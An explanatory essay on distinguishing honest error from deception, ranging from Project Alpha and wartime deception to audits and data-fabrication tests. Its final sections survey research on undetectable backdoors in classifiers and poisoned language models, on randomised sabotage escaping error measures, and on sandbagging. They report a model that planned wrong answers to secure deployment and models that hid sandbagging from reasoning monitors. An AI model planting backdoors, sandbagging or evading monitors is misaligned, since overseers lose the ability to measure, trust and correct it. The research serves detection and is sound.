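More data of the same kind may not strengthen the case for telepathy. Each new batch of correct guesses makes luck less plausible, but a cheat who could fake the first batch can probably fake the next. Telepathy and fraud then predict the new data equally well, so fraud stays 100 times likelier than telepathy. Each repetition should not count as another factor of one in ten against fraud, which would make telepathy the likelier explanation after three repeats. That factor mostly reflects doubt about whether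 the cheat has a working method, and the first success largely removes that doubt.

The reader could change his mind if another laboratory repeated the experiment with new controls. Suppose he thinks a cheat would get past those controls only one time in 10,000. If Stewart succeeded again, he would consider telepathy 100 times more likely than cheating by her or by the first laboratory. He would then have to consider whether the second laboratory was honest.

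### Project Alpha

Scientists can be bad at judging how easily a cheat would get past their controls. Wiener warned that their habits make them easy to dupe, and the American conjuror James Randi tested this in a hoax he called Project Alpha. In 1979 Washington University in St Louis set up a laboratory for psychical research with $500,000 from the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell. Two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, arranged with Randi to volunteer as psychics. Randi also wrote to the laboratory's director, the physicist Peter Phillips, offering to help and listing precautions, including not letting the subjects change the procedure during an experiment.

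The researchers identified spoons by paper tags on loops of string. The conjurors swapped the tags between measurements, so a spoon seemed to have changed shape although nobody had bent it. Randi said that he had told them to confess if anyone asked whether they were faking, and that nobody asked. The laboratory tightened its controls in 1981, after Randi criticised a film of its experiments, and most of the effects stopped. Randi revealed the hoax in 1983.

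More accurate measurements of the spoons wouldn't have helped, because the conjurors cheated when nobody was measuring. The hoax is weak evidence of how often supposed psychics cheat, since Randi arranged the cheating himself. It does suggest that one in ten may be too low an estimate of a skilled cheat's chance of getting past scientists' ordinary controls.

### Ten witnesses and one story

Several witnesses are much better than one if they are independent. Suppose ten people report an event that had a prior probability of one in a million. Each would report it nine times in ten if it had happened and one time in ten if it hadn't. Each independent report multiplies the odds by nine, so ten reports multiply them by about 3.5 billion, to about 3,500 to 1 that the event happened.

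If nine of the ten witnesses only repeat what the tenth told them, the ten reports count as one, and the odds rise ninefold. If all ten agreed to tell the story whether or not it was true, their reports don't change the odds.

We often don't know which of these is the case. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that all the witnesses have conspired to tell the story whether or not it happened. Ten matching reports then raise the odds only about 350-fold, which leaves them at about 2,900 to 1 against the event. Adding witnesses can weaken the evidence. Four matching reports raise the odds about 600-fold, the most that any number can, while 100 hardly raise them at all. This is because 100 honest witnesses who are each right nine times in ten would almost never all agree, whereas conspirators always would.

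An investigator can learn more from a few witnesses who couldn't have planned their story together than from many who could have. He can question witnesses separately about details they wouldn't have thought to agree on.

### A record of telling the truth

A source's past honesty is also weaker evidence than it looks if the source may be hostile. Under a rule Laplace proposed, a source that has made 50 true statements and no false ones has a 51/52 chance, or about 98%, of telling the truth next time. But suppose there was initially a 10% chance that the source was an enemy who would tell the truth 50 times to win trust and then lie. An honest source would have the same record, so the record doesn't reduce that 10%. The risk that the next statement is a lie is then about five times the 2% that Laplace's rule gives.

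In *Deception*, a 1972 talk for American military planners, Davis and Grabo describe how the Soviet Union announced military exercises in eastern Europe in the summer of 1968 as cover for preparing to invade Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts believed the announcements because earlier ones had always been accurate. Even after the invasion, some still wrote about the "exercises" as if they had taken place.

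Davis and Grabo argue that a deceiver has to tell the truth most of the time. If Soviet leaders had constantly lied to American presidents, nobody would have believed them when they denied sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

### Pearl Harbor and Barbarossa

Intelligence analysts receive both irrelevant reports and planted ones, and historians have disagreed about which does more to explain surprise attacks. The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the United States had plenty of evidence before the Japanese attack of December 1941, but the evidence was lost among irrelevant material. She called the evidence "signal" and the irrelevant material "noise", terms she borrowed from communication theory.

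American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which parts of Pearl Harbor. But Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships at other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack on south-east Asia or the Soviet Union, so the request was a less obvious warning then than it seems now. Wohlstetter knew that Japan had also tried to mislead the Americans, but she thought the attack surprised them mainly because they couldn't pick out the few reports that mattered.

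Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, thought this explanation didn't fit the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. In *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973), he argued that German disinformation surprised Stalin by giving him a convincing wrong answer. In Whaley's words, it left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) describes how the Germans, who couldn't hide their troops near the border, made the build-up look like an exercise connected with a planned invasion of Britain. They also encouraged Stalin's belief that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking.

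Dozens of clues to the real plan reached the Soviet Union. Stalin apparently dismissed them as attempts by Germany's enemies to provoke a war, so each warning could seem to confirm what he already thought. Better sorting of the reports might have solved his problem if it had been mainly noise, but an analyst who sorts reports by how well they fit a false story will throw out the true ones.

The difference between the two cases is less clear than this suggests, because preconceptions mattered in both. American leaders thought Japan would avoid war with a stronger country, and Stalin already expected an ultimatum. As Daniel and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether someone with a false belief would have kept it without the deception.

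### More uncertain, or certain and wrong

Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, distinguished two types of military deception. *Ambiguity-increasing* deception makes the target less sure what to believe, so that he delays or spreads his forces thinly. *Misleading* deception makes him more sure of something false, so that he prepares for the wrong attack. The US Army still uses both ideas, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *military deception* (2019).

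*Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985) illustrates the two types with a duel in which the first accurate shot wins. If one side puts out a dummy that looks exactly like the real target, the other side has a 50% chance of shooting at the dummy. If the dummy looks more real than the target, the other side will shoot at it, and the deceiver can then fire safely.

Entropy shows how the two types differ. Suppose a defender assigns attack probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to sites A, B and C, and the real attack will come at B.

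| Deceiver's effect on the defender | Probabilities of A, B and C | Entropy in bits | Belief in the true site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.52 | 40% |
| Makes all three equally likely | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 33% |
| Adds three more sites and makes all six equally likely | 0.17 each | 2.58 | 17% |
| Makes A look almost certain | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 5% |

Misleading the defender about A cuts his entropy by more than 60% but leaves him much worse prepared for an attack at B. A genuine report that B was the target could have cut his entropy by the same amount, by giving B the probability of 0.9, because entropy measures how uncertain he is, not whether he is right.

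The Allies used both types of deception in 1944. Their plan Bodyguard threatened invasions of Scandinavia, several parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, and was one reason Hitler kept forces in Norway and the Balkans. Fortitude South made the Normandy landings look like a preliminary to a larger invasion near Calais. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the landings.

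Few commanders prepare for only one possibility, so Daniel and colleagues treat the two types of deception, confusing a target and misleading him, as ends of a scale. They place Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way towards complete misdirection, because the Germans kept some troops along the rest of the coast. A target who doesn't believe a misleading story may still become less certain than he was before.

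### Whaley's numbers

Whaley also tried to measure how much deception helps an attacker. An introduction to the published version of Davis and Grabo's talk summarises his study of 168 battles from 1914 to 1968. Attackers far exceeded their aims in 17 of 50 battles with intense surprise and lost one. In 50 battles without initial surprise, they far exceeded their aims once and lost 30. Deception was a main cause or significant factor in 82% of strategic surprises, which affect a whole war or campaign, and 57% of tactical ones. Whaley told the planners that deception made surprise eight times more likely.

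That last claim depends heavily on how Whaley chose his cases. According to Van Vleet, Whaley compiled 68 strategic and 47 tactical cases because they involved surprise, deception or both, then added 54 battles with neither for comparison. Surprise occurred in 75 of the 85 cases with deception (88%) and 30 of the 84 without it (36%).

We can learn little from the 36%, because it depends on how many ordinary battles Whaley added. It would have been 100% if he had added none and about 5% if he had added ten times as many. Van Vleet warns that the tactical and comparison cases aren't random samples and that tests of statistical significance would be inappropriate, though he then assumes that the cases are representative.

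The 88% may be too high as well, since historians are more likely to write about a deception that succeeded. How cases are classified can also change the result. The original 68 strategic cases include seven deceptions that didn't achieve surprise, but a later table for an enlarged set of 93 has none, apparently because it counts only deceptions that took effect. Commanders who use deception may also be better planners in general, which could explain some of their success.

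Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* took a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30–53% of operations, compared with earlier estimates of over 80%. This is compatible with Whaley's 82%, which is the share of strategic surprises that involved deception, not the share of all operations. But it suggests that deception is less common than studies of famous surprises might lead one to think.

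### Heuer's paradox

Heuer (1981) explains in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* why greater alertness to deception can make an analyst easier to deceive. An analyst who distrusts all his evidence has to rely more on what he already believes. When he looks for planted reports to discard, he is likely to choose the ones that conflict with those beliefs. But deceivers usually reinforce what their target already thinks, so he tends to discard true reports and keep planted ones.

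Suppose an analyst thinks an attack has an 80% chance of coming in the north and a 20% chance of coming in the south. He receives two reports that say north and two that say south. If he trusts each to be right nine times in ten, they cancel out, and he still gives the north 80%. If he dismisses the two southern reports as plants, he raises the north to about 99.7%. But if the enemy actually planted the northern reports, the analyst should have dismissed those instead and given the south about 95%.

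Heuer cites ten cases from Whaley in which a side's detailed attack plans reached its enemy. The enemy believed all five fake sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones. Tossing a coin would have been right about five times in ten, instead of once. The sample is small, however, and probably unrepresentative, because a collection of attacks would omit any case in which the enemy believed a genuine plan and prepared so well that the attack never took place.

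Fake plans may be more convincing than real ones because someone has worked to make both the plans and the story of how they leaked believable. Nobody does this for a genuine leak, so real plans can look too good to be true.

Suspicion can also lead analysts to see deception where there is none. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a trick to hide preparations for an Egyptian attack, but the visit was genuine. Heuer thinks such mistakes may be common because deception is a tidy explanation for confusing events, and analysts can make almost any evidence fit it.

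James Angleton's time as head of CIA counterintelligence, from 1954 to 1974, is a notorious example of excessive suspicion. The agency spent years doubting the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko because of a theory that he was part of a Soviet "master plot", and confined him for more than three years. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) describes how this experience later led officers to the opposite mistake, a reluctance to study real Soviet deception.

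Collecting more information does not reliably help either. Heuer reports experiments in which more information generally made people more confident but not more accurate, because they interpreted it to fit what they already believed.

He recommends that analysts list several explanations, some involving deception and some not, and ask what they would expect to see if each were true. Troops near a border are consistent with both an exercise and an invasion, so they don't help much in telling the two apart. Stocks of blood in field hospitals would be better evidence, because an army needs them much more for a war than for an exercise. Analysts should also consider what is missing. If an invasion would require something that they could expect to see, its absence is evidence against one.

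Bruce describes a deception that analysts did uncover. The Soviet Union had disguised underground command posts near Moscow as research facilities. A US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of images to find changes and anomalies that didn't fit the disguise.

### What an interested party can credibly say

A listener can sometimes learn from a source he knows has a reason to mislead him. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much he can learn from what economists now call *cheap talk*, statements that the source loses nothing by making and that the listener can't check.

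Suppose a garrison needs between 0 and 100 trucks, and headquarters considers every number equally likely. The garrison's commander knows the true number and always wants ten more than that. Headquarters wants to send exactly the number needed. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number sent and the number it wants.

Suppose a commander always wants ten more trucks than he needs. If headquarters believed his figures, he would add ten to each, and if it subtracted ten, he would add 20. Headquarters therefore cannot trust an exact figure, but it can trust a vaguer report. Suppose he may say only that he needs "few" trucks, meaning fewer than 30, or "many", and headquarters sends the average for each range, which is 15 for "few" and 65 for "many". A commander who needs 20 trucks would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he says "few". One who needs 40 would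 like 50, which is closer to 65, so he says "many". Both reports are true. A commander who needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

In this example, the largest number of different statements that can be credible is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1,

where b is the difference between what the two sides want, as a share of the whole range. If the commander wants one extra truck, he can credibly distinguish seven levels of need. If he wants five extra, he can distinguish three, and if he wants 25 or more, headquarters can learn nothing from him.

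In war, the two sides' interests are usually opposed. An attacker who can say anything without penalty would avoid statements that helped the defender prepare, so a defender who understood this would ignore everything she said. The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model may learn little, but he knows what the speaker's statements mean and isn't systematically fooled. Stalin was systematically fooled, so their result is a better guide to how listeners should treat a source with a stake in their decisions than to how real listeners behave.

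Evidence that would take a lot of resources to fake deserves more weight than talk. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and reports from double agents to simulate an army opposite Calais, much of which didn't exist. The Germans had good reason to take an army there seriously, because troops waiting opposite Calais couldn't be landing in Normandy. But simulating the army took far fewer resources than keeping real divisions out of the battle.

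## Can the evidence show whether an error is random or deliberate?

The evidence often can't show whether an error is random or deliberate, because a careful deceiver can make false reports as frequent and as irregular as honest mistakes, or confine the harm to cases that nobody is likely to check. Some tests can catch a deceiver who reacts quickly, cheats often or is bad at imitating chance, but a careful one can evade each of them.

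### A forecaster who matches the climate

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster also announces rain on 30% of days. A farmer who records the announcements but not the weather will find nothing wrong with them. The table compares three forecasters who would all look the same to him.

| Forecaster | Days with rain announced | Right when announcing rain | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
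| Always right | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks days at random | 30% | 30% | 58% |
| Announces rain only on days she knows will be dry | 30% | 0% | 40% |

Economists have studied listeners in the farmer's position. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) models a listener who sees how often each message occurs but not how the sender chooses it. The sender can therefore swap true messages for false ones without being detected, as long as the frequencies stay the same. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) explains that such a listener can't distinguish between methods that produce the same frequencies. The listener can still ask whether the sender would gain from a swap. A forecaster who sells umbrellas may earn as much from a true announcement of rain as from a false one, and so gain nothing by swapping them, but a forecaster who wants to spoil the harvest gains from every false announcement.

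The farmer can expose the third forecaster by recording the weather. Someone who picks days at random would get ten announcements of rain in a row wrong only about 3% of the time, and 20 in a row less than 0.1% of the time.

She can pass this check by lying less often. Suppose an honest forecaster is wrong on 20% of days. A dishonest one who knows the weather perfectly can also be wrong on 20% of days, and can choose to lie on days when the farmer plans to cut hay. Their records of right and wrong forecasts could be identical. As on a symmetrizable channel, two explanations fit the same evidence, and the farmer will see a difference only if he thinks to compare the errors with his own plans.

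### Triggers that tests don't find

Checking against the truth also fails if the harm is rare enough. If one input in a billion triggers a harmful response, 1,000 random tests have about one chance in a million of finding it. A tester would need about 700 million tests for a 50% chance.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that better testing may not help. In one example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but the company may have planted a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

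One of their backdoors uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check that treats some digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. If a signature had only 30 binary digits, about one random application in a billion would carry a valid one, but real signatures have hundreds of digits, so the chance is far smaller.

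The proof assumes the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. Finding an application that the tampered classifier treats differently from the original would require forging a signature, so no efficient search will find one. However, an inspector who reads the classifier's code might notice the signature check, even though he couldn't pass it.

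Another of their backdoors withstands full inspection, but only in simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which it draws from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input reverses the classifier's answer. An inspector could tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones only by solving a problem about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers believe is intractable. Unlike the signature, the key is the same for every input, so someone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and then use it.

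The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company trained the classifier as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works only if the company provides only computing power, because a bank that also relies on the company's expertise has no agreed method to check. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since they show how to build a network that such training leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor that relies on small changes, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes.

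Goldwasser and other colleagues later showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the bank knows that the right credit score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an application. It can add a large random number to each entry, run the classifier on the result, and subtract the classifier's score for the random numbers alone. The classifier receives only inputs that look random, so a trigger in the application almost never reaches it. This method requires the right scores to have a simple form, and the bank may not know whether they do.

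Kaneko's reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), concerns attackers who can only plant labelled examples in the training data. Suppose an attacker uses 5,000 examples to teach a model a rule for which inputs should set off the backdoor. If the training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 5,000 examples of his own can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it either.

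Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, but when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The defender needs examples of known triggers, which he may get only after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover the backdoors of 2022, which enter through the random numbers or the network's design. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a model has one.

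### Secret changes and random audits

An observer can test for an opponent by changing his method and seeing whether the errors change. Suppose the guesser in the coin game privately tosses a coin before each block of ten rounds and favours whichever side comes up for that block. If the game uses a real coin, its results won't depend on his calls, but an opponent who watches the calls will tend to set the side the guesser isn't favouring.

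If she sets that side 60% of the time, the difference between the two kinds of block will typically reach three standard deviations after about 225 rounds, but at 51% it will take about 22,500. A random schedule matters because, if he favoured heads for a month and then tails, a gradual trend could look like a response. Controllers use the same idea when they add secret signals to their commands, and some bandit algorithms also test whether the payouts look as if an adversary chose them.

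An opponent can pass this test by not reacting until the stakes are high, like the one who waited until the 100-penny round. An oblivious adversary can't react during the test.

A response to our actions doesn't prove hostility. Bacteria respond to a drug, and a heater that is 6% too strong produces an error that changes with every command.

Random audits have a different weakness, which is that they can easily miss fraud concentrated in a few claims. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of 10,000 expense claims. If 1% of the claims are false, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a cheat instead claims the same amount of money in a single false claim, the auditor's chance of finding it is only 3%. The auditor should also choose the sample after all the claims are in, because someone who knew which claims would be checked could keep those honest.

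He can restore the 95% by picking 300 pounds at random from the total and checking the claim each belongs to, which selects claims in proportion to their size. If 1% of the money is fraudulent, this works however the cheat divides it among claims. But he has to know how much money is at stake in each claim, and an input that triggers a backdoor may look no more important than any other.

The auditor still has to decide whether a false claim was deliberate. Suppose he finds 20 errors, all in the claimants' favour. If honest slips were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about one time in a million. But claimants are more likely to notice and correct a slip that costs them money, so the slips that remain will tend to favour them even if nobody is cheating.

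### Data that are too regular

People who invent data often make them too tidy. For example, someone might report ten sets of 100 tosses of a fair coin, with exactly 50 heads in every set. Fifty is the most likely number of heads in any one set, but the chance of getting it in all ten is about one in 100 billion.

In 1936, the British statistician Ronald Fisher applied this kind of reasoning to the pea experiments of Gregor Mendel, the monk who founded genetics. Mendel's theory predicts ratios, such as three plants with yellow seeds for every one with green. Fisher added up the squared differences between Mendel's counts and the predicted counts, scaled so that chance alone would give a total of about 84. The total was about 42, and chance would produce a fit this close only about seven times in 100,000. He concluded that "the data of most, if not all, of the experiments have been falsified".

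He also found figures that fitted the theory better than Mendel's method should have allowed. To learn which plants were hybrids, Mendel grew ten offspring from each and looked for any that lacked the dominant trait. Each offspring of a hybrid has a three-quarters chance of showing that trait, so all ten will show it 5.6% of the time, and Mendel would have mistaken those hybrids for purebreds. Of 600 plants, 400 should have been hybrids, but he should have identified only about 378. Mendel reported 399. A count that high would occur by chance about one time in 30, though it would be less surprising if he sometimes grew more than ten offspring.

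*A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (Pires and Branco, 2011) accepts Fisher's calculations but offers an explanation that doesn't involve deliberate fraud. According to the summary in the lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016), Mendel may have performed several experiments and reported only the results that best fitted his theory. A rough calculation shows that this selection could be enough to account for Fisher's finding. If Mendel made 84 separate comparisons, repeated any that fell in the worst-fitting fifth of what chance would produce, and reported the better of the two results, Fisher's total would average about 44.

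The figures are good evidence that Mendel's published data are not a complete and honest record of chance results, but much weaker evidence of who altered the record, or how. Fisher suspected an assistant who knew what Mendel expected.

Modern investigators use similar tests. In 2012 the British anaesthetist John Carlisle analysed 168 clinical trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist. If researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups should differ slightly in average age, weight and other characteristics. The pattern of differences in Fujii's trials was extremely unlikely to have arisen by chance. Journals have retracted more than 170 of his papers.

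In 2016, Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published a simpler test, which checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.48. About half of the 71 psychology papers they could check this way contained at least one impossible average. Most of these papers were probably not fraudulent, because a typing mistake or an unreported missing answer can also produce an impossible average.

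Someone who understands these tests can pass them by generating data by computer with the right amount of scatter. Raw data are harder to fake convincingly than averages. In a later study of trials submitted to a medical journal, Carlisle judged that 44% of the trials with data for each patient contained false data, compared with 2% of the trials without such data. Part of this gap arose because the journal asked for raw data when a trial already looked doubtful.

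### Consistent and inconsistent errors in AI models

AI researchers have asked whether a model's errors look like a steady pursuit of the wrong goal or like confusion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's typical answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues tested models released in 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models in one family were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers inferred that failures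 of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal.

This inference depends heavily on how variance is measured. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that if the model's most common answer to a question is right, the measure counts all the model's errors on that question as variance. Let m be the share of attempts that give the most common answer and g the share that give the right answer. When each attempt produces a single answer, bias is roughly proportional to m − g and variance to 1 − m.

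| Result of 100 attempts at one question | Share of error counted as variance |
|---|---|
| 90 right, 10 giving the same wrong answer | 100% |
| 40 right, 60 giving the same wrong answer | 67% |
| 100 giving the same wrong answer | 0% |

In the top row the model makes the same mistake every time it fails, yet the measure treats its error as entirely inconsistent.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that a high share of variance doesn't show that the remaining bias is harmless, and that the paper assumes models don't scheme. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers don't want. But an adversary may have good reason to randomise. A model that sabotaged one attempt in 100, chosen at random, would still do each task properly most of the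 time, so the paper's measure would count the sabotage as variance. Thirty attempts at a task would contain no sabotage 74% of the time.

Errors can be consistent without being deliberate. A badly adjusted thermometer may always read 5 degrees too high. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and attributes this to shared misconceptions. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' wrong answers agree more often when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer.

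The way researchers run a test can also create patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern across questions when one model answered each independently. A pattern appeared when the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model.

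### Hidden ability or inability?

A model that does badly on a test may lack the ability or may be *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). Psychologists use a test to detect people who feign a disability. Someone who can't tell which of two answers is right will get about 50 questions right out of 100. They would score 30 or lower only about once in 25,000 tests, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But a person who knows how the test works can avoid detection by getting about half the questions right.

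*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for below-chance scores in three small language models, using questions with ten possible answers in four subjects. The models were told to underperform, but their scores did not fall significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. One model mostly moved its answers towards E and F, wherever the right answer was. Two of the models could avoid right answers when asked to pick the least likely option, and one of them scored as low as 2.4% this way.

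A preference for certain answer letters can reveal a lowered score, but it doesn't show intent. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a weaker one, with an adjustable setting for how far its score should fall. They could bring its score on reasoning questions within about two percentage points of a target. But at the lowest settings, up to 97% of its new errors were on a single letter, whereas the weaker model spread its errors across the letters. The model had learned an easy way to lower its score, and Gan and colleagues make no claim about what it intended. They also found that an adversary who knew about this pattern could cancel it.

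In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to models' parameters. They expected the noise to make an honest model worse, but sometimes to disrupt sandbagging before damaging the underlying ability. A model's best score with noise was 1.00 to 1.14 times its score without noise for models under normal conditions, and 1.18 to 10.3 times for those that were sandbagging.

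The difference was much smaller in a later experiment with models trained to underperform unless the input contained a password. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. Noise often improved the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a rise wasn't a reliable sign of it. Some rise is likely by luck alone, because the test takes the best score from many noisy versions.

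One of Tice and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence of purpose, because they changed the model's incentive. They gave Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, maths problems and a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well. In a control version, the note said that they would not deploy it if it did badly. With the first note, the model got 66.6% of 30 problems right, while two copies of the model with added noise got all of them right. The original model's written reasoning included a plan to give a wrong answer so that it would still be deployed.

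Such reasoning is useful evidence when a model writes it down, but its absence proves little. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a study in which models sandbagged without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning 16% to 36% of the time, by inventing false explanations. Changing the note can also fail, because a model trained to underperform until it sees a password could do equally badly with either note. A tester who doesn't know the password could mistake this for a lack of ability.
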